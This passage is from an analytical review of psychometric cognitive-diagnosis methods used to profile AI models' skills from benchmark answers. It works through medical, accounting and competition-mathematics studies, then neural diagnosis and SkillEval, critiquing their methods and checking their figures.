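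In that case, AI models that had mastered gastroenterology but not liver disorders would be a partly skilled group, and their ideal response would be the group's own share of right answers. Suppose that all 41 were provisionally in this group and solved each liver question 90 percent of the time. An AI model with 14 right answers out of 15 would be at a distance of 14 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.95 from its group and 1 from full mastery, so it would stay in the group that lacks the skill. Only an AI model with no mistakes would leave. This would not explain the ECG result as easily, because 47 extra labels cannot cover all 48 ECG questions.

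Both explanations are inferences from the published formulas and counts, not findings of Zheng and colleagues, whose software may have handled these cases differently. The AI models may still have a real gap in their knowledge of the liver. If they solved 90 percent of the liver questions, the verdict is an artefact, but if they solved 30 percent, something is wrong with either their knowledge or the questions, and a specialist should read the questions that none of them solved. Rerunning the analysis with a cap on the weights, and then with each question left out in turn, would show whether a few questions decide the result. The best test would be to give the models new liver questions.

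A table of raw percentages would also be more useful to a hospital than the current profiles by Zheng and colleagues. *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* includes such a table for other medical questions, which a language model sorted by specialty. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 61 percent of the cardiology questions and 71 percent of the haematology questions. In the profiles by Zheng and colleagues, the same model has a 1 for both specialties.

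### Seventy accounting concepts

The finance study had a similar problem, though it used a very different method. In *From Scores to Skills*, Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a test from the syllabus of China's exam for certified public accountants. Three people with finance training (an undergraduate, a master's student and an associate professor) wrote 210 questions, three for each of 70 concepts such as fixed assets or leases. They checked each other's questions and labels and agreed very closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement.

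Thirty AI models took the test, answering every question ten times. Kuang and colleagues call their framework FinCDM, but the statistical method behind it is *non-negative matrix co-factorization*. It approximates two tables at once:

minimize ‖W ∘ (X − EU)‖² + β‖Q − EV‖² + λ_E‖E‖² + λ_U‖U‖² + λ_V‖V‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of a table's squared entries, and no entry of E, U or V may be negative. The symbols mean the following:

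- X is the table of answers, with a row per question and a column per AI model, and Q is the Q-matrix.
- E describes each question by its values on T hidden factors. U gives each AI model's strength on those factors, and V links the factors to the 70 concepts.
- W weights the entries of X, which makes it possible to skip missing answers.
- β sets how much the Q-matrix matters compared with the answers, and the λ terms keep the values in E, U and V small.

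The method then computes an AI model's mastery of a concept by multiplying the AI model's strength on each hidden factor by that factor's link to the concept and adding up the products. The result is the corresponding entry of F = UᵀV.

Kuang and colleagues say that DINA inspired this method, but the method keeps little of it. It does not model slips or guesses, and it does not assume that a question requires all its skills together. Strength on one hidden factor can make up for weakness on another. The method treats the Q-matrix as a second table to approximate rather than a fixed rule, so answers to questions on leases can affect an AI model's estimated mastery of tax.

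The size of the mastery values is also partly arbitrary. With one question, one AI model, one concept and one hidden factor, setting E = 1, U = 0.8 and V = 1 gives a predicted answer of 0.8, a predicted Q-matrix entry of 1 and a mastery of 0.8. Halving E and doubling U and V gives the same predictions but raises the mastery to 3.2. Only the λ terms favour one set of values over the other. Kuang and colleagues count a concept as mastered if its "mastery probability" is above 0.9, but do not explain how they turn the entries of F into probabilities.

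Kuang and colleagues' account of how the answers arise also does not match the formula they minimize. In their account, the chance of a right answer is a logistic function of the product of a question's and an AI model's factor values, but the formula leaves out the logistic function. The factor values cannot be negative, so the account implies a chance of at least 50 percent on every question, yet Falcon-7B answered only 10 percent correctly.

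### Mastery counts that don't match the answers

Kuang and colleagues also labelled 101 accounting questions from FinEval, an older Chinese benchmark, which cover 38 of the concepts. These are some of the results on both tests:

| AI model | New test: concepts mastered (of 70) | New test: right answers | FinEval: concepts mastered (of 38) | FinEval: right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4 | 40 | 63% | 7 | 69% |
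| Claude 3.7 | 39 | 77% | 11 | 76% |
| Doubao 256k | 34 | 84% | 6 | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33 | 84% | 13 | 87% |
| Baichuan2 | 17 | 39% | 7 | 39% |

GLM4 mastered the most concepts on the new test, although it answered far fewer questions correctly than Doubao 256k. It is hard to believe that this happened because GLM4's mistakes were concentrated in a few areas, although in principle that could give an AI model a lower score and more mastered concepts. Doubao 256k got about 34 of the 210 questions wrong, so it must have answered all three questions correctly for at least 36 of the 70 concepts. The method counts only 34 concepts as mastered, which is fewer than even the strictest rule based on the number of right answers per concept would give.

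This calculation assumes that each answer is scored as right or wrong, as in the formulas. Kuang and colleagues averaged the ten responses to each question for the reported scores, and may have used these averages in the diagnosis too. Even so, it is hard to see why Doubao 256k, which had more than twice as many right answers as Baichuan2, should master fewer FinEval concepts.

Doubao 256k and Gemini 2.5 Pro both got 84 percent of the questions right, but the diagnosis found Gemini stronger on leases and contingencies, and Doubao stronger on long-term investment, financing and working capital. The comparison is meant to show differences that are not visible in a single score. These differences may be real, but two models that each had an 84 percent chance of getting any question right, and made their mistakes independently, would still differ on about 34 of the 70 concepts in whether they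 got all three questions right. The number would be smaller if both models tended to miss the same hard questions. Repeating the test with new questions on the same concepts would show which differences last.

Kuang and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.94 for their method, against 0.71 for a neural diagnostic model and 0.75 for one based on a graph of concepts. They got the 0.94 by multiplying E by U to reconstruct the table of answers, then comparing the result with the same answers they had used to estimate E and U. With enough hidden factors, such a reconstruction is always perfect. If T is 30, for example, E can be a copy of the answer table, with one factor for each AI model. Kuang and colleagues do not report T. A fair test would hide some of the answers, fit the method to the rest and predict the hidden ones. Even a good result would show only that the method predicts answers well,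 since predictions can be accurate even if the 70 mastery values are wrong.

Kuang and colleagues also checked the diagnosis of one AI model, Claude 3.5, by hand. According to FinCDM, it had not mastered two concepts, and it had answered all six questions on them incorrectly. Five auditing experts then labelled the six questions without seeing the original labels. Four of them chose the same two concepts throughout, and the fifth differed on two questions. This is good evidence that the labels are right, but an AI model with no right answers on a concept is the easiest case to diagnose, and simply counting right answers would have given the same result. The concepts that Doubao 256k answered perfectly and still did not "master" would be a harder test. The publication database of Britain's National Centre for Text Mining lists the study only as a 2025 preprint, with no later version that might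 explain these cases.

Even with a better method, three questions per concept would probably be too few. Three is the minimum that meets DINA's identifiability conditions, which apply to an unlimited number of examinees. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, had 41 AI models answer mathematics questions covering 35 skills. A language model labelled the questions, and experts reviewed all the skills and a tenth of the labels. The AI models' estimated skills agreed poorly with their share of right answers on the relevant questions only for skills with fewer than ten questions in the benchmark.

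## Can DINA be fitted to thousands of models and questions?

In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (March 2026), Liu, Xu and Gu fitted DINA to the answers that 2,765 AI models gave to 903 competition mathematics problems, and diagnosed the models on 28 skills. Neither the medical study nor the accounting study fitted DINA itself.

With 28 skills there are about 268 million possible profiles, so each round of the ordinary EM algorithm would have to compute about 742 billion probabilities. Experts would also have to judge each of the more than 25,000 entries in the Q-matrix.

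Liu, Xu and Gu therefore estimate the profiles, the Q-matrix, and the slip and guess probabilities together. This is risky on a short school test, but a benchmark provides hundreds of answers per examinee, which may be enough to determine each profile.

### A first Q-matrix from the text of the problems

The method starts with a rough Q-matrix that needs no experts:

1. An embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, converts each problem and its worked solution into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar numbers.
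2. UMAP, a technique that shortens such lists while keeping similar texts close together, reduces each list to 20 numbers.
3. A clustering program groups problems that lie close together. Liu, Xu and Gu adjusted the distances so that the groups would stay within the benchmark's seven subject areas, such as algebra and number theory. They ended up with 28 clusters of at least ten problems each.
4. Each cluster counts as a skill, and each problem gets a 1 for its own cluster and a 0 for the other 27.

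*SkillEval* (2026) also groups benchmark items into skill clusters, 100 of them by default.

Clusters of similar texts are closer to topics than to skills, and their names can be misleading. The cluster called "Triangle Inequality" includes a problem about the areas between concentric circles and another about a rope wound around a pole. This first table also lists only one skill per problem, so information about which skills a problem combines has to come from the AI models' answers.

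The table serves as a prior, so fitting the model to the answers can change its entries. In the mathematics application, Liu, Xu and Gu gave each entry a 90 percent chance of being correct. This prior is looser than it seems, because each row has 27 zeros. If each zero has a 10 percent chance of really being a 1, a problem requires on average 2.7 skills that the table doesn't list.

### Changing one entry at a time

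Instead of going through all the profiles, the algorithm repeatedly redraws single entries. For AI model i and skill k, it holds everything else at its current value and computes

log-odds(α_ik = 1) = Σ_j [ℓ_ij(with k) − ℓ_ij(without k)]

The sum runs over the items that require skill k. ℓ_ij(with k) is the log probability of the AI model's actual answer to item j if the model has skill k, and ℓ_ij(without k) is the log probability of that answer if it doesn't. If the model lacks another skill that the item requires, the two terms are equal and the item has no influence.

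Suppose that three items have a slip of 0.1 and a guess of 0.2, and that the AI model has every other skill they require. A right answer adds log(0.9/0.2), or 1.50, to the log-odds, and a wrong one adds log(0.1/0.8), or −2.08. Two right answers and one wrong one give log-odds of 0.93, a probability of 72 percent. The program then draws a 1 with that probability and moves on to the next entry.

An entry of the Q-matrix works the same way, except that the sum runs over AI models and includes the prior:

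log-odds(q_jk = 1) = Σ_i [ℓ_ij(k required) − ℓ_ij(k not required)] + log(r_jk / (1 − r_jk))

Here r_jk is the prior probability that item j requires skill k. Only AI models that lack skill k but have all the other skills listed for the item provide evidence about whether the item requires skill k. It probably does if these models mostly fail the item, and probably doesn't if they mostly succeed.

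With a prior of 90 percent, the last term is 2.2 or −2.2. In the example above, one wrong answer from a relevant AI model adds 2.1, almost as much. When hundreds of AI models are relevant to an entry, the text of the problem therefore has little influence on the result.

After each round of draws, the program counts how many AI models have all the skills an item requires, and how many of those solve it. It averages these counts with those from earlier rounds, giving each new round less weight, and computes the slips and guesses from the averages. This method is called *stochastic approximation EM*. For the mathematics data, one round redraws about 103,000 entries. Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of AI models, items and skills.

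### Conditions for recovering the profiles

Gu and Xu (2020), in *A Joint MLE Approach to Large-Scale Structured Latent Attribute Analysis*, developed a similar algorithm without the prior, and proved when joint estimation works. As the numbers of examinees and items both grow, the share of examinees with a wrong profile and the share of items with a wrong row in the Q-matrix shrink towards zero. The main conditions are these:

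- On every item, examinees with all the required skills have a clearly better chance of success than the others, and no chance is extremely close to 0 or 1.
- For every skill, a certain share of the items require only that skill. There is also a limit to how many skills an item can require.
- Every possible profile occurs in a certain share of the examinees.
- The number of skills grows slowly compared with the number of items.

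If the number of skills stays fixed and the items separate the examinees well, the bound on the errors is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so four times as many items would about halve it.

The mathematics data cannot meet the condition on profiles, since 2,765 AI models can have at most 2,765 of the 268 million possible profiles. The proof also applies only to estimates that maximize the likelihood exactly, which the algorithm only approximates. The method may still work, because the conditions are sufficient but may not all be necessary. Gu and Xu also show that when the answers follow a more general model, fitting DINA can still recover part of the profiles and the Q-matrix, and sometimes all of both. But for data of this size, simulations are better evidence than the theorem.

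### Simulated examinees

Liu, Xu and Gu simulated 64 settings, each 100 times, with 500 to 3,000 examinees. They made the reference Q-matrix by replacing a tenth of the true one's entries with random zeros and ones, so about 95 percent of its entries were already correct. The table shows how often the method recovered an examinee's whole profile in the settings with 3,000 examinees and a weak prior of 60 percent.

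| Skills | Items | Slip and guess of 0.2 | Slip and guess of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1,000 | 100% | 96% |
| 15 | 2,000 | 100% | 99.9% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 98% | 61% |
| 30 | 2,000 | 100% | 94% |

Even in the worst of these cases, 98 percent of the individual skills were classified correctly. But because each profile covered 30 skills, about four in ten profiles contained at least one error.

Adding examinees hardly helps with this, because the evidence about an examinee's skills comes mostly from that examinee's own answers. In the same case, going from 1,000 to 3,000 examinees raised the share of correct profiles only from 60 to 61 percent. Adding examinees does improve the Q-matrix, however. With 500 examinees, 86 percent of the items had exactly the right list of skills, and with 3,000 almost all did.

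The largest case, with 3,000 examinees, 2,000 items and 30 skills, took less than seven minutes on average. Software that goes through every skill profile could not handle a problem of that size.

The simulated answers followed DINA exactly, however, and half of the simulated items required a single skill. Real benchmark questions may be less convenient.

### Twenty-eight skills in competition mathematics

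The real data are AI models' answers to the benchmark MATH Level 5. According to Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*, it consists of the 1,324 hardest test problems in the larger MATH collection, which draws on American school competitions. The answers come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face of AI models with downloadable weights. Liu, Xu and Gu started with 4,491 AI models and removed the 1,726 AI models and 421 problems that had less than 5 percent right answers.

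They illustrate the revised Q-matrix with 45 problems chosen to cover all 28 skills. For 14 of them, the method kept the original skill and added no others. One of these 14 problems is to evaluate i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1, and it keeps the label "Nonlinear Root and Complex Numbers".

In another 29 problems, the method kept the original skill and added others. One of these problems, originally labeled "Range of Functions", is to find the smallest distance between the origin and a parabola. The method added "Solve Equations", which is reasonable because the solution ends with an equation.

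The last two problems lost their original label. In one, two quadratic equations with real coefficients a and b share a root, and the task is to find all possible values of a + b. The method replaced "Complex Numbers and Roots" with "Solve Equations" and "Range of Functions". Liu, Xu and Gu defend the change by arguing that the solution requires no explicit calculation with complex numbers. But one of the two answers comes from a shared root that is not a real number, and an AI model that considered only real roots would miss it. The original label seems at least as good as the new ones.

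Liu, Xu and Gu describe some of the added labels in five of the 45 problems as noise. The worst case is a problem about when a system of three linear equations has a nontrivial solution. Its labels list seven required skills, including "Game Theory with Integers" and "Word Problem with Percentage". Under DINA, these labels imply that an AI model that is bad at percentages can only guess at a problem about determinants.

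Some of the labels they defend are also doubtful. One problem involves applying a zigzag function 2,005 times. They justify adding the skill "Circles and Angles" by citing a deep mathematical link between such functions and rotation. A mathematician labelling the problem without seeing the result would probably not have thought of this. Blind labelling, as done by the auditing experts in the accounting study, would be a fairer test.

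As in the mechanics test, general ability could explain many of the extra labels. Suppose that an item requires skill A but not skill X, and that 500 AI models have A but lack X. These models are weaker overall, so they solve the item 25 percent of the time, while models with both skills solve it 75 percent of the time. If the program currently estimates a guessing rate of 15 percent and a success rate of 50 percent for models with A, the 375 wrong answers add 199 to the log-odds that the item requires X. The 125 right answers subtract about 150, and the prior subtracts 2.2. The program will almost certainly add X to the item's required skills, although the item doesn't require it.

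The label "Solve Equations" may have spread in this way. The method added it to 12 of the 29 problems with new skills, including one about rolling three dice and one about counting palindromes. Liu, Xu and Gu suggest extending the method to models with several layers, in which broader capabilities underlie the narrow skills. That might help, because the upper layer could then account for differences in general strength.

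### Masters that fail half the time

For the 903 problems, the average guessing parameter is 0.15, and AI models with all the required skills succeed only 53 percent of the time on average. That success rate could instead be 47 percent, because the study is inconsistent about what 0.53 measures. In its formulas, 0.53 is the average chance of success, but the text calls it the slipping parameter and reports a correlation of −0.88 between this parameter and the share of AI models that solve the item. A negative correlation makes sense only if the parameter is a slip.

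Either way, the slips are far larger than the 0.30 in the noisiest simulations. But the guesses are smaller, so the success rates of the two groups differ by 38 percentage points (or 32, if 0.53 is the slip), compared with 40 in those simulations. The closest simulated case is therefore the one with 30 skills and 1,000 noisy items, in which 61 percent of the profiles were completely right. The real profiles are probably less accurate, because the real problems differ in quality and many of them require a long list of skills.

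When an AI model has all the required skills but still fails half the problems, the skills are probably too broad, like the content domains in the Korean medical exam. Carelessness would hardly explain so many failures. The skill "Circles and Angles", for example, covers both the hands of a clock and the angles of a pentagon. Every study of AI models that uses such broad skills faces the problem of what "mastery" can mean when models that have it fail this often.

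Liu, Xu and Gu also average each AI model's mastery probabilities over the 28 skills and compare the result with the model's share of right answers. The rank correlation is 0.96, which they take as support for the estimates. It shows that the estimates aren't absurd, but also that anyone who wants to rank the AI models could just count right answers. The profiles are useful only if the differences between skills are real, which an average over all the skills can't show. The study does not test whether the profiles predict hidden answers better than a single ability score does.

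### Why Llama 2 came out ahead of Llama 3

Average mastery across all the AI models ranges from 31 percent for "Congruence and Modular" to 50 percent for "Integer Constraints" and "Common Divisors or Multiples". The study also compares families of AI models that share a base model. The Qwen family does best, with average mastery mostly between 55 and 75 percent. Most other families lie between 25 and 45 percent. DeepSeek's results are uneven, with 58 percent for common divisors and 20 percent for vector operations.

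In most families, newer generations do better, but Llama is the exception. The Llama 2 models have higher average mastery than the Llama 3 models, and they answer 28.5 percent of questions correctly, compared with 12.1 percent for Llama 3, 15.7 percent for Llama 3.1 and 11.9 percent for Llama 3.2.

This is the reverse of what the original models can do. Microsoft's catalogue page *Meta Llama 3 8B* lists a MATH score of 30.0 percent for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The corresponding Llama 2 models score 3.8 percent (7 billion parameters) and 6.7 percent (13 billion). Those scores cover problems of all levels, so both Llama 2 models would probably score below 5 percent on the hardest level, and the filter would remove them.

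The Llama 2 models that remain are therefore probably unusual, such as variants that other developers trained further on mathematics. Suppose 95 of 100 Llama 2 variants solve 2 percent of the problems and five specialized ones solve 30 percent. The average is 3.4 percent before the filter and 30 percent after it. If all the Llama 3 variants solve 12 percent, they all pass the filter, and Llama 2 appears far ahead. Wrong entries for the base model could have a similar effect. The published averages don't show which explanation is right, but a table with the number of AI models in each family before and after filtering would help.

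The scoring may have distorted the comparison too. AI models were originally supposed to end with a fixed sentence containing the answer, and the leaderboard often marked right answers wrong if they came in another form. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that a new scoring program raised the average result by 4.66 percentage points. Scores more than doubled for the Qwen models and almost tripled for the DeepSeek models.

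Liu, Xu and Gu do not say whether their data come from before or after this change. If they used the old scores, some of the "skills" partly measure whether an AI model writes its answers in the expected form. The old program failed on some answers in matrix notation, which could be one reason for DeepSeek's poor result on vectors. The filter would also have removed some capable AI models only because of how they wrote their answers.

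### The same benchmark in 2026

The AI models in the study are old. A post by burtenshaw on Hugging Face announced in March 2025 that the leaderboard had been retired, so the data include no newer models.

Small AI models have since come close to solving the whole MATH collection. *SAT* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, solves 95.0 percent of MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from all levels. Level 5 makes up about a quarter of the full test set, so the sample should contain roughly 130 Level 5 problems. Even if all 25 of Qwen3-4B's mistakes were on Level 5 problems, it would have solved about 80 percent of them.

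The strongest AI models are now tested on much harder questions, such as the math problems in FrontierMath. Claude Fable 5 solves 87 percent of the problems in FrontierMath's three easier tiers and 88 percent of those in the hardest, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

The fitted DINA model has no profile that describes an AI model that solves nearly all of the 903 problems. The best possible profile has all 28 skills, and for an AI model with that profile, DINA predicts right answers to only about 53 percent of the problems. An AI model that solves nearly all of them would get a 1 for every skill, so DINA could not distinguish it from a much weaker AI model from 2024 with the same profile.

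## Does a neural version predict how AI models answer new questions?

DINA gives all AI models with the same skill profile the same chance of solving an item, although they may differ in how well they have mastered each skill. *Neural cognitive diagnosis* instead gives each examinee a level between 0 and 1 on every skill, and a small neural network turns these levels into a chance of solving the item. The computer adjusts the levels gradually, so it doesn't have to go through all 2^K possible profiles of K skills. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cognitive Diagnosis for Intelligent Education Systems*, developed the method for online learning. One of their data sets covered hundreds of skills, and students had answered only about two questions on each skill they had practised.

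### How the network combines skill levels

For each skill k, the model compares the examinee's level with the difficulty of item j:

x_k = q_jk · (h_k − d_jk) · a_j

Here h_k is the examinee's level on skill k, d_jk is how much of that skill item j demands, a_j is the item's discrimination, and q_jk is the Q-matrix entry. The Q-matrix sets x_k to 0 for every skill the item does not require. The network then converts the x values into a chance of success.

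Suppose Ana has levels of 0.9 for subtracting numerators, 0.7 for separating and 0.2 for borrowing, and that 7 3/5 − 4/5 has difficulties of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 for those skills and a discrimination of 1. The x values are then 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4. The neural version estimates from the data how far strength in subtraction can make up for weakness in borrowing, which DINA does not allow.

In an unrestricted network, a higher level in borrowing might lower the predicted chance of success, which would make the levels meaningless. Wang and colleagues prevent this by allowing no negative weights. Each layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies an increasing function, so a higher skill level can never lower the predicted chance. When they removed either this restriction or the Q-matrix, the levels were a much poorer guide to which students did better on each skill's questions.

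All items share one network, but they can follow different rules. For example, in a network with a single unit, the chance of success on an item that requires skills A and B could be 1 / (1 + exp(−4 · (x_A + x_B))). In the table, each level is either 0 or 1 and the discrimination is 1.

| Difficulty in both skills | Neither skill | One skill | Both skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
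| 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.998 |

The hard item behaves much like a DINA item and the easy one much like a DINO item, although only the difficulty has changed.

This flexibility makes the neural network harder to interpret than DINA. A researcher can read DINA's slips and guesses directly and test its "and" rule item by item, but can't interpret the network's weights this way. The network's skill levels are meaningful only in comparison with one another. If we added 0.1 to every examinee's borrowing level and to every item's borrowing difficulty, all the predictions would stay the same, as long as the values remained between 0 and 1. A skill level is therefore not a probability of mastery or an expected share of right answers, and a cutoff of 0.5 would be arbitrary. The network also gives a single number for each skill, without the measure of certainty that DINA's posterior probabilities provide.

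Wang and colleagues hid a fifth of each student's answers and predicted them from the rest. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Model | School exams | Online tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| DINA | 0.686 | 0.676 |
| One-ability IRT | 0.795 | 0.685 |
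| Multidimensional IRT | 0.813 | 0.719 |
| Neural cognitive diagnosis | 0.820 | 0.749 |

On both data sets, DINA did worse than a model with a single ability. The neural version did best, but its lead over multidimensional IRT was tiny on the exams. A variant that also used the question text to correct the Q-matrix reached 0.835 on the exams.

### Camilla and the image classifiers

In *Multi-Dimensional Ability Diagnosis for Machine Learning Algorithms*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied the same ideas to machine learning programs. Their framework, Camilla, treats algorithms as examinees and data points as items. They tested 353 algorithms that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic, 42 that sorted CIFAR-100 images into 100 classes, 22 that estimated how well chemical compounds dissolve in water, and 157 that estimated diamond prices. For the last two tasks, each answer received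 a score between 0 and 1 that rose as the error fell, instead of being marked right or wrong.

Camilla has two versions. The basic one uses a Q-matrix and a formula like that of multidimensional IRT. For CIFAR-100, each image class counts as a skill. The full version uses a neural network and estimates from the answers how strongly each item depends on each of several unnamed skills, so it needs no Q-matrix. These are the AUC values for predicting hidden answers:

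| Model | Titanic | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One-ability IRT | 0.914 | 0.880 |
| Multidimensional IRT | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| Camilla, basic version | 0.948 | 0.896 |
| Neural cognitive diagnosis | 0.951 | 0.918 |
| Camilla, full version | 0.960 | 0.920 |

On CIFAR-100, the full version and neural cognitive diagnosis, which uses the named classes, predict almost equally well. Naming the skills therefore made predictions hardly any worse, and the advantage over the basic version probably came from the network. It can't have come from a better rule for combining skills, because each image belongs to only one class.

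Where no Q-matrix existed, Camilla's average prediction error was about half that of one-ability IRT for the diamonds (0.075 against 0.152), but only slightly lower for the compounds (0.195 against 0.203). Without a Q-matrix, the skills also have no names, so a developer can't do much with a weakness in one of them.

The named profiles are easier to use. Two image classifiers, ResNet101 and DenseNet121, had similar overall accuracy, but DenseNet121 was clearly better at babies, clocks and houses and worse at lobsters, sharks and plates. Liu and colleagues caution that the network's settings may make the results less stable. They add that testing more algorithms makes the estimates more precise.

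### Questions that nobody has answered

Camilla can predict one algorithm's answer to a question only if other algorithms have already answered it, because it estimates the question's difficulty from their answers. The difficulty of an entirely new question has to be estimated from something other than answers.

Zhang and colleagues, whose 35 mathematical skills came up earlier, gave all new items the same difficulty. Their neural model still predicted answers with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.89 on new items from the same benchmark and 0.77 to 0.86 on items from another one. One-ability IRT, their comparison, scored 0.50. But if every item has the same difficulty, a one-ability model must give an AI model the same chance of answering every item correctly, so its AUC for that AI model has to be 0.50.

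The neural model may have succeeded mostly because some skills are hard for all AI models. A fairer baseline would predict each new item from the average success rate of all the AI models on items with the same skills. If the neural model outperformed this baseline, that would suggest the individual profiles improve its predictions.

In *SkillEval* (October 2026), Arda, Cui and colleagues instead estimate the difficulty and discrimination of a new item from its text. They use 36 million answers that 3,811 AI models gave to 9,523 items from five benchmarks:

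- MATH contains competition problems.
- BBH is a collection of varied reasoning puzzles.
- GPQA asks graduate-level science questions.
- MuSR requires reasoning over long stories, such as finding a murderer.
- IFEval checks whether an AI model follows instructions, such as a word limit.

### A hundred skills named by a language model

The language model GPT-4o-mini read each item and named two to four skills needed to answer it. This produced 13,276 different phrases, which a clustering program merged into 100 skills by similarity of meaning. After merging, an item requires 1.5 skills on average. One cluster, about nested true and false statements, has 1,880 items, while 36 of the 100 have fewer than ten.

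Three engineers judged 780 item-skill pairs, and a majority accepted 83.6 percent of the labels. This is reasonably good, but the engineers saw revised names for the skills and judged only whether a listed skill was necessary, not whether a necessary one was missing. Some of the original names are misleading. For example, the "Quadratic Formula" cluster includes a problem about where √(√(x² − 16) − 3) is defined, which doesn't require the quadratic formula.

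Arda and colleagues then trained the neural model five times from different random starting points. For each skill, they checked whether the same AI models came out strong and weak each time, and found an average correlation of 0.96. For IRTNet, a neural form of multidimensional IRT without named skills, ability estimates correlated at about 0 between runs. The axes of such a model can rotate freely, which might make most of this mismatch harmless, but the correlation was still only 0.10 to 0.43 after the best possible rotation.

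The 0.96 shows that the fitting is reproducible when the Q-matrix stays the same. It doesn't show that the 100 skills are the right ones, since a fixed table of arbitrary groups might also give stable results. It also doesn't measure whether the labelling is reproducible. When GPT-4o-mini labelled the mathematics and science items twice, the overlap in wording was 0.73, where 1 means identical labels. The overlap was 0.37 between labels made with a worked solution in view and labels made without one.

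### Better for benchmark scores than for single answers

At least one other method predicts individual answers better than SkillEval does. In the table, "familiar items" have answers from other AI models in the training data, and "new items" have no answers there.

| Model | AUC, familiar items | AUC, new items |
|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter IRT, one ability | 0.862 | cannot predict |
| IRTNet (1,024 abilities) | 0.817 | 0.754 |
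| SkillEval (100 skills) | 0.817 | 0.722 |

Ordinary IRT, with one ability per model, predicts answers to familiar items clearly more accurately than SkillEval does with a hundred skills. This doesn't prove that the skills are useless, because IRT estimates each item's difficulty directly from the answers, while SkillEval infers it from the text. A fairer comparison would give both models the same information about difficulty. For new items, the one-ability model could use difficulties estimated from the text. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the skills help with new items.

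One of SkillEval's experiments suggests that separate skill profiles help very little in predicting single answers. Arda and colleagues took 200 AI models that were not in the training data and predicted which new items each would solve. When they gave all 200 the same average profile, the AUC within each AI model was 0.682. When they estimated a separate profile for each one from 7,618 answers, it rose to 0.693. Almost all of the predictions' success came from knowing which items are hard for AI models in general.

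SkillEval is better at predicting AI models' scores on whole benchmarks. Arda and colleagues averaged the predicted chances over the new items in each benchmark and compared the result with the models' actual scores. SkillEval's correlation was 0.977 for MATH and 0.966 for IFEval, compared with 0.852 and 0.718 for a smaller version of IRTNet. When all five benchmarks were pooled, IRTNet was slightly ahead, at 0.993 to 0.989. Its errors on different benchmarks partly cancel out, and BBH, on which both methods do well, supplies 61 percent of the new items.

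A method can be worse at predicting single answers but better at predicting scores, because errors about an item's difficulty affect all AI models alike and hardly change their ranking. Scores matter more for comparing AI models, but the natural baseline for predicting them is simply an AI model's percentage of right answers on the other items of the same benchmark.

### One item that requires both skills and one that doesn't

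Arda and colleagues use two new items to illustrate how skills combine. The first, a BBH puzzle in which people trade books, requires tracking a sequence of events (skill 1) and who has which object (skill 2). The second, an IFEval task, requires meeting a word count (skill 1) and adapting dialogue into Urdu (skill 2). The table shows how many AI models in each group solved them.

| Item | Neither skill | Skill 1 only | Skill 2 only | Both skills |
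|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book trading | 10% | 33% | 22% | 74% |
| Word count and Urdu | 12% | 97% | 42% | 93% |

The book puzzle is roughly conjunctive. If the effects of the two skills simply added up, 33 + 22 − 10 = 45 percent of the AI models with both skills would solve it, but the actual figure is much higher. DINA would not fit perfectly either, because it assumes the same success rate for the first three groups.

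Arda and colleagues call the second item compensatory. The word count skill is enough on its own, but most AI models with only the Urdu skill fail the item. Perhaps the item requires only the word count skill, and AI models with only the Urdu skill do better than those with neither because they are stronger overall.

### What the skills add to ordinary scores

An AI model that is good at everything will have high skill levels and high accuracy on every skill, even if the 100 labels are meaningless. Arda and colleagues therefore checked how much of the link between skill level and accuracy remains after removing the effect of general strength. For each skill, they used the AI models' overall accuracy to predict both the skill level and the accuracy on new items requiring that skill. They then correlated the errors of the two predictions, which gives a *partial correlation*, and averaged it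 over the 41 skills with at least ten new items.

| What they removed | Partial correlation | With shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of the 5 benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.02 | not reported |

The shuffled labels assign new items to skills at random within each benchmark. They still give 0.22 in the first row because a skill level partly reflects how well an AI model does on the benchmark the skill comes from. When accuracy on each benchmark is controlled for, a small link remains only with the real labels, so the skill levels contain some information that the five benchmark scores do not.

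The last row matters most. The benchmarks are already divided into subtasks, such as one BBH task about who is lying and another about cause and effect. If we know an AI model's percentage on each of the 38 subtasks, also knowing its skill level barely improves our predictions of how it will do on new items that require the skill. The differences between AI models are real, but a table of 38 percentages already shows them and is easier to understand.

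The skills might still be useful for a benchmark without subtasks, or for combining items from several benchmarks. Some of the accuracies in this test are based on only ten items, so chance weakens all the correlations. But it also affects the correlation of 0.35, so it can't explain the fall to 0.02.

### Choosing an AI model for each question

If AI models differ in their skills, a program could send each question to the one most likely to answer it correctly. This is called *routing*. Arda and colleagues tried it on 1,905 new items, with all 3,811 AI models to choose from:

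| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 40.5% |
| Top AI model by one-ability IRT | 61.1% |
| AI model with the best training score | 61.6% |
| Best AI model on the 10 most similar items | 62.1% |
| IRTNet | 63.1% |
| SkillEval | 65.7% |

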